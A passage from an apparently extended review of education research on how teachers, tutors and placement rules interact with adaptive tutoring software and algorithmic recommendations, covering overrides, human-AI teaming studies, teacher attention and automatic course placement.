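The RAND trial found no clear benefit in high schools in the first year and a gain of about 0.2 SD in the second. But in the schools that Israni and colleagues studied, pupils used the program less in the second year. The median pupil spent 24 hours on it, down from 33, and worked through 228 problems, down from 309. Teachers moved pupils more often, and some schools in Texas, Kentucky and Michigan asked the company to reorder topics, usually to fit state standards or the timing of tests.

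This result and the finding that moved pupils scored lower can both be true, because they compare different things. The 0.2 SD is the difference between schools that had the program and schools that didn't, while the 0.15 SD is the difference between pupils in the same class. A school could raise everyone's scores by teaching an important topic earlier, even if the few pupils whom teachers pulled out of a section halfway fell behind their classmates. When a teacher moved the whole class, there were no classmates to compare with, so the 0.15 SD estimate provides little evidence about whole-class moves.

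One pattern in the records fits this explanation. Across all pupils, those whom teachers moved more often tended to improve slightly more between the first and last tests. The loss appears only when pupils are compared with their classmates.

Teachers and administrators may have used information the program didn't have when they changed the order of topics for a whole school. They knew what the state test covered and when pupils would take it. In the second year, more pupils worked on equations with the unknown on both sides than in the first, even though they spent less time on the program overall. Israni and colleagues suggest that teachers may have found the unit especially effective, that pupils may have struggled with the topic, or that the topic may have featured prominently in an upcoming test.

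The better second year has other possible explanations. By then the teachers had a year's experience with the course, which included textbooks as well as software, and they may have taught it better. The pupils were also different. Because nobody assigned schools at random to follow the program closely or loosely, the trial can't show that flexibility produced the gain. But it makes it hard to argue that schools need to follow the recommended sequence exactly to benefit from such a program.

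### Tutors who rejected correct advice

In the algebra study, nobody knows which of the program's recommendations were right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *AI Knows Best?* by using a task for which two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already agreed the right answers. The 95 participants read what a tutor had said to a pupil who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether it was effective praise. Effective praise names something specific the pupil did and credits effort, so "good job" doesn't count.

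The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. All first took a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged 20 examples without AI and 20 with each of four versions of GPT-4's advice: its verdict alone, or its verdict with a written reason, highlighted words, or both. The researchers chose the examples so that the advice was right exactly 80% of the time. The table compares working alone with seeing only the verdict.

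| | Tutors alone | Tutors with the AI's verdict | Online recruits alone | Online recruits with the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Wrong on examples the AI got right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 22.3% | 13.4% |
| Wrong on examples the AI got wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 53.6% | 75.5% |

The online recruits were more prone to accepting the AI's advice when it was wrong (over-reliance), while the tutors were more prone to rejecting it when it was right (under-reliance). Because the advice was usually right, the recruits were correct more often, in 75% of their judgements across all five versions against 71% for the tutors. Neither group matched the 80% that the AI achieved alone.

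These figures show how a review can make decisions worse. Out of 100 recommendations like these, the tutors would correct about seven of the 20 wrong ones and reject about 16 of the 80 right ones, for a net loss of nearly ten correct decisions. Even ignoring the time it takes, their review would be worth having only if following a wrong recommendation did at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

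The last row of the table helps to explain why they caught so few errors. Even without AI, both groups got about half of those examples wrong, so the cases the AI got wrong were hard for people too. Reviewers are more useful when they make different mistakes from the software.

Written explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and had no significant effect on accuracy. The tutors took about six seconds per example with the verdict alone and ten to twelve with an explanation. When a vendor advertises an explanation for every recommendation, that feature may therefore slow teachers' decisions without improving them.

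The study is weak evidence about experienced teachers, though. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and without AI they did no better than the online recruits, who averaged 39. Some of the advice they rejected may also have been debatable, since the two senior tutors who set the answers sometimes disagreed. Above all, the participants knew only what the screen showed them about the pupils. A teacher who knows that a particular boy hates being praised in front of others could not have used that knowledge. The experiment therefore measured how well people override advice when they have no extra knowledge, which is probably when they should override it least.

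### When people and AI do better together

The tutors' results are typical of a much larger body of research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. The tasks ranged from diagnosing disease to spotting fake reviews, and few were related to schools.

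On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale similar to standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same set-up and an AI that was 73% accurate each time.

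| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. To do better than the AI, that person had to know when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice on it, and that people who can barely detect fake reviews can't tell good advice about them from bad.

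The combination also did better when the task was to create something than when it was to choose between options. The average was a loss of 0.27 for choices and a gain of 0.19 for creative tasks, though there were so few results for creative tasks that the gain could be due to chance. This may be one reason the LearnLM tutors seem to have done better than the tutors who judged praise. Someone who can rewrite a message can keep the good part of a draft and fix the rest, but a reviewer who can only say yes or no has to accept or reject all of it.

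More capable AI hasn't changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 the new review covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results measured the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small.

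The 2026 analysis found that combinations of people and AI worked better when they divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. The studies weren't designed to test this, so other differences between them may explain the result. But it suggests another way to organise a review. A school could let the program estimate which skills a pupil lacks and let the teacher decide how much practice to set, when to set it and what it should replace, instead of asking the teacher to check everything the program recommends.

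Critics think these averages understate how well people could do with AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. A typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 decisions, and only ten of the papers included any feedback on whether people had been right. When people got both this feedback and an explanation from the AI, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.30, though the range of plausible values included a small loss. When they got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31.

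No study in the set varied the feedback deliberately, so Berger and colleagues can't say that it caused the difference. That explanation seems plausible, though, and schools are much like the experiments without feedback. A teacher who rejects a recommendation in October rarely finds out what would have happened if they had accepted it. The outcome they do see, such as a summer test score, arrives months later and reflects many other influences.

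The experiments also need an agreed measure of success, which is a greater limitation in schools than in identifying birds. If the recommendation from the girl's program conflicts with her father's view of whether 40 minutes of fractions is worth a lost recess, no one can say which is "the better of the two" until someone decides what counts as doing well.

### Which overrides to trust

An override is most likely to help when the teacher has relevant information about the pupil that the program lacks, and most likely to do harm when the teacher has no additional information and is no better than the program at the task. The examples in the table range between these two cases.

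| Override | What it rests on | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A teacher discounts a week of poor answers because the pupil was ill | A fact missing from the data | Probably sound, though none of these studies tested it |
| A tutor drops a question because the pupil is losing patience | A better reading of a conversation the AI can also see | Pupils did well, but the trial can't credit the edits |
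| A school changes the order of topics to suit the state test | Knowledge of the test | Went with better results, possibly for other reasons |
| A teacher moves a pupil on because the class has finished the topic | The timetable | Probably costs some algebra, for benefits nobody measured |
| A tutor rejects the AI's verdict on general experience alone | Confidence | Lowered accuracy when the AI was right 80% of the time |

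A tutor who edits a draft because a pupil is losing patience has the same messages from the pupil that LearnLM had. Good judgement can still justify the override, but this assumes that the tutor is better than the software at that particular task, which a school can test. It could send the tutor's edited replies in a randomly chosen half of the chats and the original drafts, checked for safety, in the other half, then compare how pupils do on the next topic.

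A teacher can check if a change comes from habit by asking whether they would have made it for any pupil in the class. If the girl's teacher shortens everyone's practice to 20 minutes because 40 always seems too long, he isn't using what he knows about her. He may still be right, but he is disagreeing with the program's general rule, and the school should settle that for all its pupils rather than leave it to each teacher. If he shortens hers because she gets lost when the denominators differ, and more of the same problems won't help, his reason is specific to her and he can check it with ten problems on paper.

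The teacher should be slower to override the program's assessment that the student is weak on fractions, since the program has hundreds of her answers and its assessment turned out to be right. But it has no information about what she does at recess, so the teacher and her father have to judge what she would lose by doing the extra practice.

Teachers sometimes override the system for the sake of a pupil's wellbeing, rather than from habit or because they have better information. A teacher may accept that a pupil would learn more algebra by staying on a section and still move her because she has been miserable for a fortnight. That decision will count as a loss on an algebra test and on any measure of how often teachers follow good advice. The teacher should note the reason at the time, so that anyone reading the records later can tell the decision apart from one made to keep the class together.

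## Deciding which pupils get a teacher's time

While a class works with tutoring software, the teacher repeatedly has to choose which pupil to visit next. In a 45-minute lesson with 25 pupils, an equal split would give each pupil less than two minutes, even if the teacher did nothing else. The software can flag pupils who are stuck or have stopped working, but the teacher decides whether to go to them or to someone else. In the classes researchers have studied, teachers mostly visited pupils who had stopped working, and tended to return to pupils they had already helped.

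### What the software and the teacher can see

Researchers use simple rules to sort pupils into four states from their clicks. The last column gives examples of what a flag can miss.

| State | Rule | What the flag can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | No action in the software for two minutes | The pupil is working on paper |
| Struggling | Three or more attempts at a skill without mastering it | The pupil never learned an earlier idea |
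| Misusing the software | Rapid guessing, or clicking through the hints | The pupil is bored |
| Doing well | Errors in under 20% of the last ten actions | The work is too easy |

A teacher sees faces, posture and raised hands, and remembers what happened yesterday, but can't watch 25 screens at once. The girl in the invented case would probably count as struggling when fractions have different denominators. She looks busy from across the room and no longer puts her hand up, so without a flag her teacher could easily overlook her.

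### Returning to the same pupils

In *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects*, Jin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) first asked nine middle-school maths teachers how they chose whom to visit. The teachers most often ranked idleness and misuse as the most urgent signals. They also wanted to share their time fairly. One said a pupil who had already had help twice in a lesson probably needed one-to-one time later. Another said pupils could solve a problem with their teammates about 70% of the time, so it was better to listen before stepping in.

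The researchers then analysed a school year of MATHia records covering 339 pupils in 14 classes. After visiting a pupil, teachers could press a "Mark as Helped" button in LiveLab, MATHia's dashboard for teachers. They logged help in 6.8% of sessions for pupils they had helped before, compared with 2.6% for pupils they had not helped before.

Much of that gap has other causes, since some pupils need more help and some teachers make or log more visits. After adjusting for idle time, class size and lasting differences between pupils and between classes, Jin and colleagues found that earlier help raised the odds of another visit by 32%. That would raise a 2.6% chance of a visit to about 3.4%. Idle time was a stronger predictor, with the odds of a visit 2.7 times as high, and pupils in larger sessions were slightly more likely to get a visit.

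However, pupils who had been idle in one session were slightly less likely to get a teacher's help in the next, and pupils who had received help were more likely to get it again.

The benefit of a visit didn't measurably outlast the session. Pupils who got help also tended to master more new skills that day, though the correlation was weak (0.13), and they mastered no more than expected in the following session. This doesn't show that the visits failed, because the next session often covers different skills and teachers tend to choose pupils who are having more difficulty. Some teachers may also have just given pupils the answer, but the records don't include what anyone said.

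Teachers also logged help in only about 4% of sessions, even though the researchers had picked classes whose teachers used the logging button relatively often. If teachers press it mainly for pupils they are watching closely, the figures exaggerate how often they return to the same pupils. There was only about one logged visit per pupil over the year, so even random visits would have left about a third of pupils with none.

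### Idle pupils and struggling pupils

Jin, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Help?*, had already analysed nearly the same records, so their results aren't independent confirmation. They divided lessons into 15-minute slices and looked at which pupil states occurred in the same slice as a teacher's visit. Idle pupils had about three times the odds of a visit. They found no clear difference between struggling pupils and others, but the estimate was so imprecise that struggling pupils' odds could have been anywhere from a fifth to nearly three times those of other pupils.

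Struggling pupils had about 2.5 times the odds of asking the software for a hint, while idle pupils were no more likely than others to ask. *Who to Help?* suggests that teachers notice idleness because it is visible, whereas a pupil typing wrong answers looks much like one typing right answers. An idle pupil may also need only a word of encouragement, so the visit may take little time.

The slices don't show whether the idleness or the visit came first. A pupil who stops typing for two minutes to listen to the teacher also counts as idle, so the visit may have caused some of the idleness. It is also unclear why pupils who were more likely to get visits learned slightly faster from the software. The visits may have helped them, or teachers may prefer to return to pupils who respond well. Pupils' starting knowledge made no difference to their chance of a visit.

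### Lumilo

An earlier project tried to make struggling pupils as visible as idle ones. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, smart glasses that showed teachers a symbol above each pupil's head. A red question mark meant the pupil was unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software. Teachers could select a pupil to see which skills the pupil was struggling with and examples of recent errors. They often used these examples to second-guess the software's diagnosis.

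The researchers tested the glasses with eight teachers in 18 middle-school classes, and 286 pupils completed the study. They assigned each class at random to one of three arrangements:

- The teacher wore no glasses and walked around as usual.
- The teacher wore glasses that could show a pupil's screen from a distance, but gave no analysis.
- The teacher wore the full version, with the symbols and the details of pupils' errors.

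Pupils took a test on linear equations, worked with a tutoring program for two lessons, and took another test. They learned most when their teacher had the full version of the glasses and least when the teacher had no glasses. Teachers with the full version spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test. Those pupils gained more than similar pupils in the other classes, while high scorers did about equally well in all three arrangements.

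However, The Hechinger Report notes that more than half of the gain also appeared when teachers wore the glasses without the analysis. Pupils worked harder when they saw the glasses, apparently because they thought the teacher was watching. Holstein expected this effect to fade and didn't want pupils to feel policed. Two lessons on one topic also can't show whether the rest of the gain would last.

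The glasses also prompted teachers to talk to pupils. In a pilot, Lumilo flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling, and learned that the pupil's partner had broken up with them at the weekend. The teacher offered the pupil a day off from maths. The flag was probably right about the behaviour, but a teacher relying on it alone would have told the pupil to get back to work.

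A successor, Lumilo 2, is in development until mid-2027. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024), a grant summary from the US government's education research institute, describes two planned experiments. One will compare live information with information that doesn't update during the lesson. The other will test whether teachers do better when the tool also recommends whom to help and how. The researchers plan to measure pupils' sense of belonging and their confidence in maths, which the first trial's tests of equation solving couldn't measure.

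### Sending tutors to weaker pupils first

A school can also set a rule in advance about who gets visits. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested one with 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at an American school. The pupils practised maths on IXL, and from the spring, university students tutored them by video during two sessions a week. Tutors visited pupils who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test. Each tutor had about four of these pupils and spent seven or eight minutes with each. Pupils at or above the median had to ask for help. One tutor covered about ten of them and spent one to three minutes with each.

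In the autumn, every pupil had used the software without tutors, so the researchers could compare how much each group's progress changed when the tutors arrived. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap between the groups that stays the same all year. The table shows growth on the MAP test as a multiple of the national norm, for the 287 pupils closest to the median.

| How pupils got help in spring | Autumn growth, software only | Spring growth, with tutors | Change |
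|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors came to them (below the median) | 1.19 | 2.18 | +0.99 |
| They asked for it (at or above the median) | 1.46 | 1.70 | +0.24 |

The difference between the two changes was 0.75, or two to three points on the test, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Across the full sample, the difference was similar in size and clearer, but growth among the pupils who had to ask fell slightly, from 1.66 to 1.54. The rule therefore seems to have improved test results for the weaker half, with little sign of a gain for the stronger half.

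Near the median, pupils in both groups spent 25% more time practising in IXL on average and became proficient in 36% more skills. In the full sample, the stronger group added about eight skills and the weaker group about five, so the gap between them widened in IXL even though the gap in test growth narrowed.

Gurung and colleagues also compared pupils just below the median with pupils just above it, who should be much alike apart from the kind of help they got. They found no significant difference in growth. This is consistent with the median being a good place to divide the pupils, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that it is. The results also suggested that pupils further below the median benefited more, but the study could not establish this.

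All pupils had tutors in the spring, so other changes at the school could explain part of the overall gain. Average scores rose by 13 points in fifth grade, where the norm was 4, but by only 3 in sixth and seventh grade, which is about the norm. The weaker pupils also got several times as much tutor time, so their gain may have come as much from the extra time as from not having to ask for help. Pupils often changed tutors between sessions, so the study can't show what a lasting relationship would add.

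### Who gets attention when a tutor has two pupils

A tutor may also favour some pupils unintentionally. *Educator Attention* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.16 million remarks by 125 tutors who taught early reading to pairs of young children by video. A language model classified each remark as meant for one child, the other or both, and the researchers added up how long the tutor spoke to each child.

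On average, the weaker reader in a pair got 2.3 percentage points more of the tutor's attention, but the difference depended on who the children were.

| Pair | Extra attention for the weaker reader, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A weaker boy with a stronger girl | +9.1 |
| A weaker girl with a stronger boy | −1.4 |
| Two Black children | +8.6 |
| A weaker Black child with a stronger child who isn't Black | About 0 |
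| Two children learning English | −4.6 |

In a 20-minute session, nine percentage points come to less than two minutes, but the pairs mostly stayed together all year. Tutors may not have been responding to gender itself. Boys may have interrupted more or wandered off more often, and the analysis left out what the children said and did. Whatever the cause, the result is the same for a quiet girl paired with such a boy. The classifier was also wrong about more than a quarter of the remarks the researchers tested it on, so small differences deserve less weight than large ones.

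### Favouritism, habit or a relationship

The reading tutors' behaviour makes it harder to assume that teachers give their time to the pupils who need it most. Teachers who return to the same pupils may do so out of habit, because they like them, or because they have seated them near the front. If so, each repeat visit takes time from a pupil who may need it more.

But a teacher may also return to a pupil because the first visit revealed a problem that takes more than one conversation to fix. A pupil who expects the teacher to come back on Thursday may keep trying until then, or admit to being lost. No flag records this, and the count of new skills in the next session would probably miss it. Jin and colleagues add that some pupils may need or request more help all year. In NC State's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly*, a press release about the study, Jin says that teachers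 have "their own definitions of fairness", which don't have to mean equal time for everyone.

The 32% figure fits any of these explanations. To distinguish between them, a school would need to record more than whether a visit took place.

| What to record | If it is habit or favouritism | If it is a useful relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the visit, and why | The teacher stops at the same desks without a particular reason | The teacher is following something up, or the pupil asks |
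| Visits after the pupil's work improves | They continue as before | They become shorter or serve a new purpose |
| Whether the pupil asks for help when stuck | No change over the term | The pupil asks sooner, perhaps in other lessons too |
| Pupils with the same flags and few visits | They wait longer and fall behind | They get help from classmates or at another time |

Even these records couldn't prove that the visits caused any improvement, because teachers choose whom to visit, but a trial could. In a randomly chosen half of the classes, the dashboard would list the pupils who had gone longest without a visit, and teachers would visit them first. After a term, researchers could compare these classes with the rest on paper tests and short confidence surveys, looking separately at pupils who used to be visited rarely and those who used to be visited most. If the rarely visited pupils gained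 and the others lost nothing, teachers had probably been choosing whom to visit out of habit.

### A rule for the lesson

A teacher can see more pupils by keeping visits short. Teachers using Lumilo averaged about 24 seconds a visit, though they often came back. *Brief but Impactful* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied remote tutors, whose visits lasted much longer. Pupils completed more steps per minute while a tutor was with them, 41% more in a ten-minute visit and 48% more in a 20-minute one, so doubling the time added little to their pace. Visits late in the session had a larger effect, but an early one helped to prevent a decline. The most effective tutors gave pupils a concrete next step, while general praise did little.

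These figures measure pace, which can rise because the tutor is supplying the steps. The analysis also left out visits when the pupil did nothing in the software, which probably makes visits look better than they were. Still, the results favour several short visits over one long one.

For a class of 25, a workable rule might be:

1. Pass every pupil once near the start. At 24 seconds each, this takes ten minutes plus walking time.
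2. Then visit pupils flagged as struggling, and give idle pupils a quick word on the way. Ask what is going on before acting on the flag.
3. Keep the last ten minutes for pupils the teacher is concerned about, whether or not they have a flag.
4. If a pupil needs a third visit for the same problem, arrange a separate time.
5. Once a week, check who has had no individual help for a fortnight, and start with them in the next lesson.

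Nobody has tested this combination, and a teacher should be free to depart from it when a child is upset. The last ten minutes give the teacher time to act on what the flags miss. The weekly check matters because a teacher is unlikely to remember who got no visit. If it shows that the girl's teacher has visited her desk in every lesson for a month, he can continue, but he should be able to explain what the visits are for and make sure that the other pupils who struggle with fractions that have different denominators have had a visit too.

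## Placement decisions: when the score, the teacher and the parent disagree

A pupil placed in the wrong maths group may stay there for a year, while a teacher who visits the wrong desk can correct the mistake in the next lesson. Schools have used test scores and formulas to place pupils for decades, so researchers have been able to compare these rules with the choices of teachers and parents. Schools are generally less likely to overlook able children when they first apply the same rule to every pupil and then let people object.

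None of the cases in the table involves a chatbot or an adaptive system, and most involve only a test score.

| Case | What makes the first move | Is it AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Gifted programme in Florida | A score on one short test | No |
| Advanced maths in North Carolina, Texas and Dallas | A score on the state test | No |
| Accelerated maths in Wake County, North Carolina | A model that predicts success from past test scores | A statistical forecast, like an early-warning model |
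| Secondary-school tracks in the Netherlands | A test score, compared with the teacher's advice | No |
| First courses at seven New York colleges | A formula that combines school grades and test scores | A simple formula, though its designers call it an algorithm |

### The children nobody referred

Until 2005, a large Florida school district relied on teachers and parents to refer children for its gifted programme. Pupils needed an IQ of 130, or 116 if they were learning English or came from a low-income family. Even with the lower threshold, Black and Hispanic children made up 60% of the district's pupils but only 28% of its gifted third-graders.

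In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal test that took less than an hour. High scorers then took a full IQ test, and the IQ thresholds stayed the same. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it.

| Pupils | Gifted before screening | Gifted after | Rise in the odds, adjusted for the existing trend |
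|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | 174% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | 118% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | 74% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | 12% (could be chance) |

After the same adjustment, about 2.5 in every 100 disadvantaged pupils qualified only because of the screening. That is roughly 450 children over two years, more than teachers and parents would have found among these pupils without the screening.

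The disadvantaged children whom screening found had about the same average IQ as those who would have got in without it, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more. But they scored lower on the state's reading and maths tests, and their parents were much less likely to speak English. Teachers and parents had apparently been looking for good schoolwork and fluent English, and missed able children who had neither.

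The district suspended the screening in 2010 to save money, and by 2011 the share of third-graders identified as gifted had fallen back to its old level. After several years of screening, adults still had not learned to spot these children without it. This is the strongest evidence on placement against relying on people to identify children first.

Parents and teachers still had a say after the IQ test, so screening didn't remove human judgement. About a third of the disadvantaged pupils who reached the threshold did not enter the programme, compared with about one in seven of the other pupils who reached it. Parents could also pay for a private IQ test and skip the district's queue. Card and Giuliano studied a single district and measured who got into the programme, not what the children gained from it.

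### Automatic enrolment in advanced maths

Some American states now apply the same idea to maths courses. A North Carolina law, *Advanced courses in mathematics*, requires schools to enrol every pupil who gets the top grade on the state maths test in the next advanced course, if the school offers one. A teacher who thinks the pupil isn't ready can't block the placement, and the school can remove the pupil only with written consent from a parent who has been told that the test result earned the place.

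In the year before the law, about 2,100 eighth-graders with the top grade were not taking Math 1, the first high-school math course, according to *Automatic Enrollment in Advanced Courses* (Plucker, Berg and Kuwayama, 2024). By 2025–26, only 491 of the 14,164 eligible eighth-graders had no place in an advanced course. Across grades 6 to 12, 92% of the 70,763 eligible pupils had a place, according to the NC Department of Public Instruction's *Advanced Courses in Mathematics* (2025).

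Some groups were more likely than others to be among the remaining 8%. Schools had placed 92% of eligible white pupils, 86% of eligible Black pupils and 79% of those who were learning English or homeless. In 17 districts, 70% or fewer of the eligible pupils had places, and some small districts say they can't find enough maths teachers. Many of the pupils without places were 12th-graders, who may already have met their maths requirements. The state doesn't record which parents declined a place, so nobody can tell how many pupils went without one because their parents refused and how many because their schools ignored the rule.

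Texas passed a similar law in 2023. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Middle School Advanced Mathematics Program*, schools must enrol sixth-graders in advanced maths if they were in the top 40% on the fifth-grade maths test or a local measure, unless a parent opts out. Dallas had introduced its own rule in 2019–20 for pupils who met the state's grade-level standard.

*Closing the Gaps* (Vargas Castaño, Antoine and Miller, 2026) compares Dallas with a weighted mix of four similar Texas districts that had no such rule. The share of pupils who took Algebra I before high school rose by 11.7 percentage points more in Dallas than in that mix. Axios' *How Dallas schools boosted diversity in honors classes* (2023) reports a much larger rise, from 20% to 60% of eighth-graders, using the district's own figures. The figures cover different years, and only the study is designed to exclude changes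 that would have happened anyway. Most of the extra pupils coped, though the pass rate in one year group fell from nearly 100% to about 90%.

In Dallas the gap between Hispanic and white pupils narrowed from 21 to 13 percentage points, but the gap between Black and white pupils stayed at about 30. Automatic placement helps only pupils who meet the standard, and 35% of Black pupils did, compared with 54% of Hispanic and 70% of white pupils. Nearly half of the Black pupils also left the district during middle school. So automatic placement can stop adults from overlooking pupils who are ready for a course, but it can't make up for earlier teaching that left others unprepared.

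Telling families about an advanced course does much less than enrolling the child in it. *Examining Effects of Advanced Course Automatic Enrollment Policies and Automatic Notification Tools*, from the American Institutes for Research, describes a randomised trial in 110 schools of a tool that identified ninth-graders ready for advanced courses and notified them, their families and their counsellors. Overall, pupils were no more likely to take an advanced course in 10th grade, although those learning English were. They were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to plan to take one in 11th grade, but plans can change.

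By contrast, automatic enrolment in Washington State got more pupils into advanced courses, and average grades and graduation rates stayed stable. It had no significant effect on whether pupils went to college. AIR suggests this may be because enrolment in the last two years of school comes too late.

### When a prediction places a child

Wake County came closest to letting software place children. From 2010 the district used a model from the SAS Institute, a software company, to predict each pupil's chance of passing the state algebra exam, and recommended accelerated maths to everyone with a chance of at least 70%. Within two years the share of middle-school pupils in accelerated maths rose from 40% to nearly 70%. *Middle School Math Acceleration and Equitable Access to 8th Grade Algebra* (Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2015) found that placement came to depend more on skill and less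 on income and race. Pupils in the accelerated courses had larger classes.

Dougherty, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *Objective course placement and college readiness*, followed pupils who had only just qualified for the accelerated track. Acceleration had no clear short-term effect on their test scores. They generally passed the harder courses, but mostly with Cs and Ds, and each year about a third of those still on the track left it. Acceleration made them over 20 percentage points more likely to say they planned to attend a four-year college. It also made pupils from better-off families over 40 points more likely to take precalculus by 11th grade, but made almost no difference for low-income pupils.

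So a rule that admits children fairly may still help some much more than others. The study didn't measure how two years of Cs and Ds affected pupils' confidence, which might be a teacher's or parent's main worry.

The 70% threshold also contains a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let q be the chance that a pupil succeeds in the harder course, B the benefit if the pupil does, and C the harm if the pupil doesn't. The harder course is the better choice if

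q × B > (1 − q) × C, or equivalently q > C / (B + C)

A threshold of 0.70 makes sense if failing does about 2.3 times (0.70/0.30) as much harm as succeeding does good. If the harm and the good are equal, the threshold should be 0.50. A school that buys a placement tool should ask who chose its threshold, because a vendor can't know how much harm a failed course does at that school.

Dropping the threshold altogether is risky. Chicago made all ninth-graders take algebra in 1997, and its stronger pupils' grades and test scores fell. When California pushed most eighth-graders into algebra, tenth-grade scores fell, especially in larger districts. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that Wake County avoided clear harm partly because it left out the least prepared pupils.

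### The Dutch rule

Dutch children move to different kinds of secondary school at about 12, and their primary school advises which track suits them. The school gives provisional advice before the pupil takes a test. Since 2023–24, a school must raise its advice if the test points to a higher track, unless it can justify not doing so in the pupil's interest. The school doesn't lower its advice if the test points to a lower track. Cito (2024), a Dutch test developer, notes another narrow exception for some pupils advised to take practical education, the most hands-on track.

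About 28% of pupils score above their provisional advice, according to an April 2026 government letter to the Dutch lower house of parliament. Before the rule, schools could revise the advice but did so for fewer than 30% of these pupils, compared with 71% in 2024–25. About 29 schools still revised rarely or never. Many revisions were only partial, such as a change from one track to a choice of two.

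Children from poorer families and children with family origins outside Europe are more likely to get advice that is too low. For the second group, the letter to the Tweede Kamer attributes this mainly to family background. Schools underestimated these children no more often than others of similar social and economic status, and those who qualified for a revision were more likely to get one. Girls have also benefited, with about 8,500 getting higher advice after the 2022 test and 21,000 after the rule took effect, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer.

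These figures show that schools followed the rule, but not that the pupils did well on the higher track. *Overgang van het primair naar het voortgezet onderwijs* (2026), a government letter from July, mentions an ongoing study of where the first group is in its third year of secondary school. The government also plans to replace the six competing tests with one, amid concern about whether their results are comparable. Differences in difficulty between tests matter more when a score can override a teacher's judgement.

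A rule that takes the higher of two estimates will place some pupils too high, even if neither estimate is biased. Suppose the errors of the teacher and the test are independent and follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. The higher estimate then exceeds the pupil's true level by an average of

σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

This drawback is acceptable if placing a pupil too low does more harm than placing one too high. Some pupils will also need an easy way to move back down.

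### Algorithmic placement in seven colleges

The best experiment on placement by formula involved adults. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) studied two-year colleges in New York State that normally used a placement test to decide who could start college-level maths or English and who had to take a remedial course first. Students pay for remedial courses but earn no credits towards a degree from them.

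The researchers built a formula for each college to predict whether a student would get at least a C in the college-level course. It used high-school grades and other information, such as placement-test scores and years since leaving school. Teaching staff chose a cut-off intended to keep pass rates where they had been. From 2016 to 2018, the colleges randomly assigned 12,526 students to be placed by either the test or the formula. Neither students nor instructors knew which method had placed a student.

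| Result of using the formula | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Placements that differed from the test's | 23% | 55% |
| Share of those that were higher | 67% | 90% |
| Rise in students who took a college-level course in the first term | 2.6 points | 13.6 points |
| Rise in students who passed one in the first term | 1.9 points | 7 points |

Students passed 63% of the credits they attempted under the formula, almost the same as the 64% under the test. Students recommended for college-level work only by the formula had pass rates at least ten percentage points higher than those recommended only by the test.

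The formula was also fairer. At one college, almost every student qualified for the college-level course by at least one method, so the researchers could compare students who were equally likely to pass. Under the test, Black students were 15 percentage points less likely than comparable white students to get into college-level maths. Under the formula, the gap was six or seven points. For Hispanic students, the gap shrank from 14 points to one or two.

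Much of the improvement in prediction came from high-school grades, which combine the judgements of many teachers over several years and cover every student. Human judgement did badly in Florida, but there it depended on one adult noticing a child and referring them. A school designing a placement rule should probably use both grades and test scores.

The experiment's findings apply only partly to children. It compared a formula with a test, not with a teacher or parent, and nobody could use what they knew about a student to override the formula. The students were mostly adults, who can judge for themselves whether a course is worth the risk of failing. A seven-year-old has few marks for a formula to use and may spend years in the wrong group. The researchers counted credits but didn't ask whether students felt out of their depth.

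Two of its warnings do apply to schools. The first is that past records show how pupils did in the advanced course only for those who were allowed to take it. In English, a model built on such records had nearly twice the prediction error of one built on almost all students, though in maths the errors were similar. A vendor that tests its tool only on pupils teachers had already chosen may therefore overstate the tool's accuracy.

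A prediction that a student will pass a course doesn't show which course would help that student most. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only 10% of students gained from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English. Using a formula based on expected benefit instead of one based on the chance of passing would have changed 63% of maths placements. If very few students gain from a remedial course, improving it may do more good than placing students more accurately.

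### Opting out of a chance and opting out of a burden

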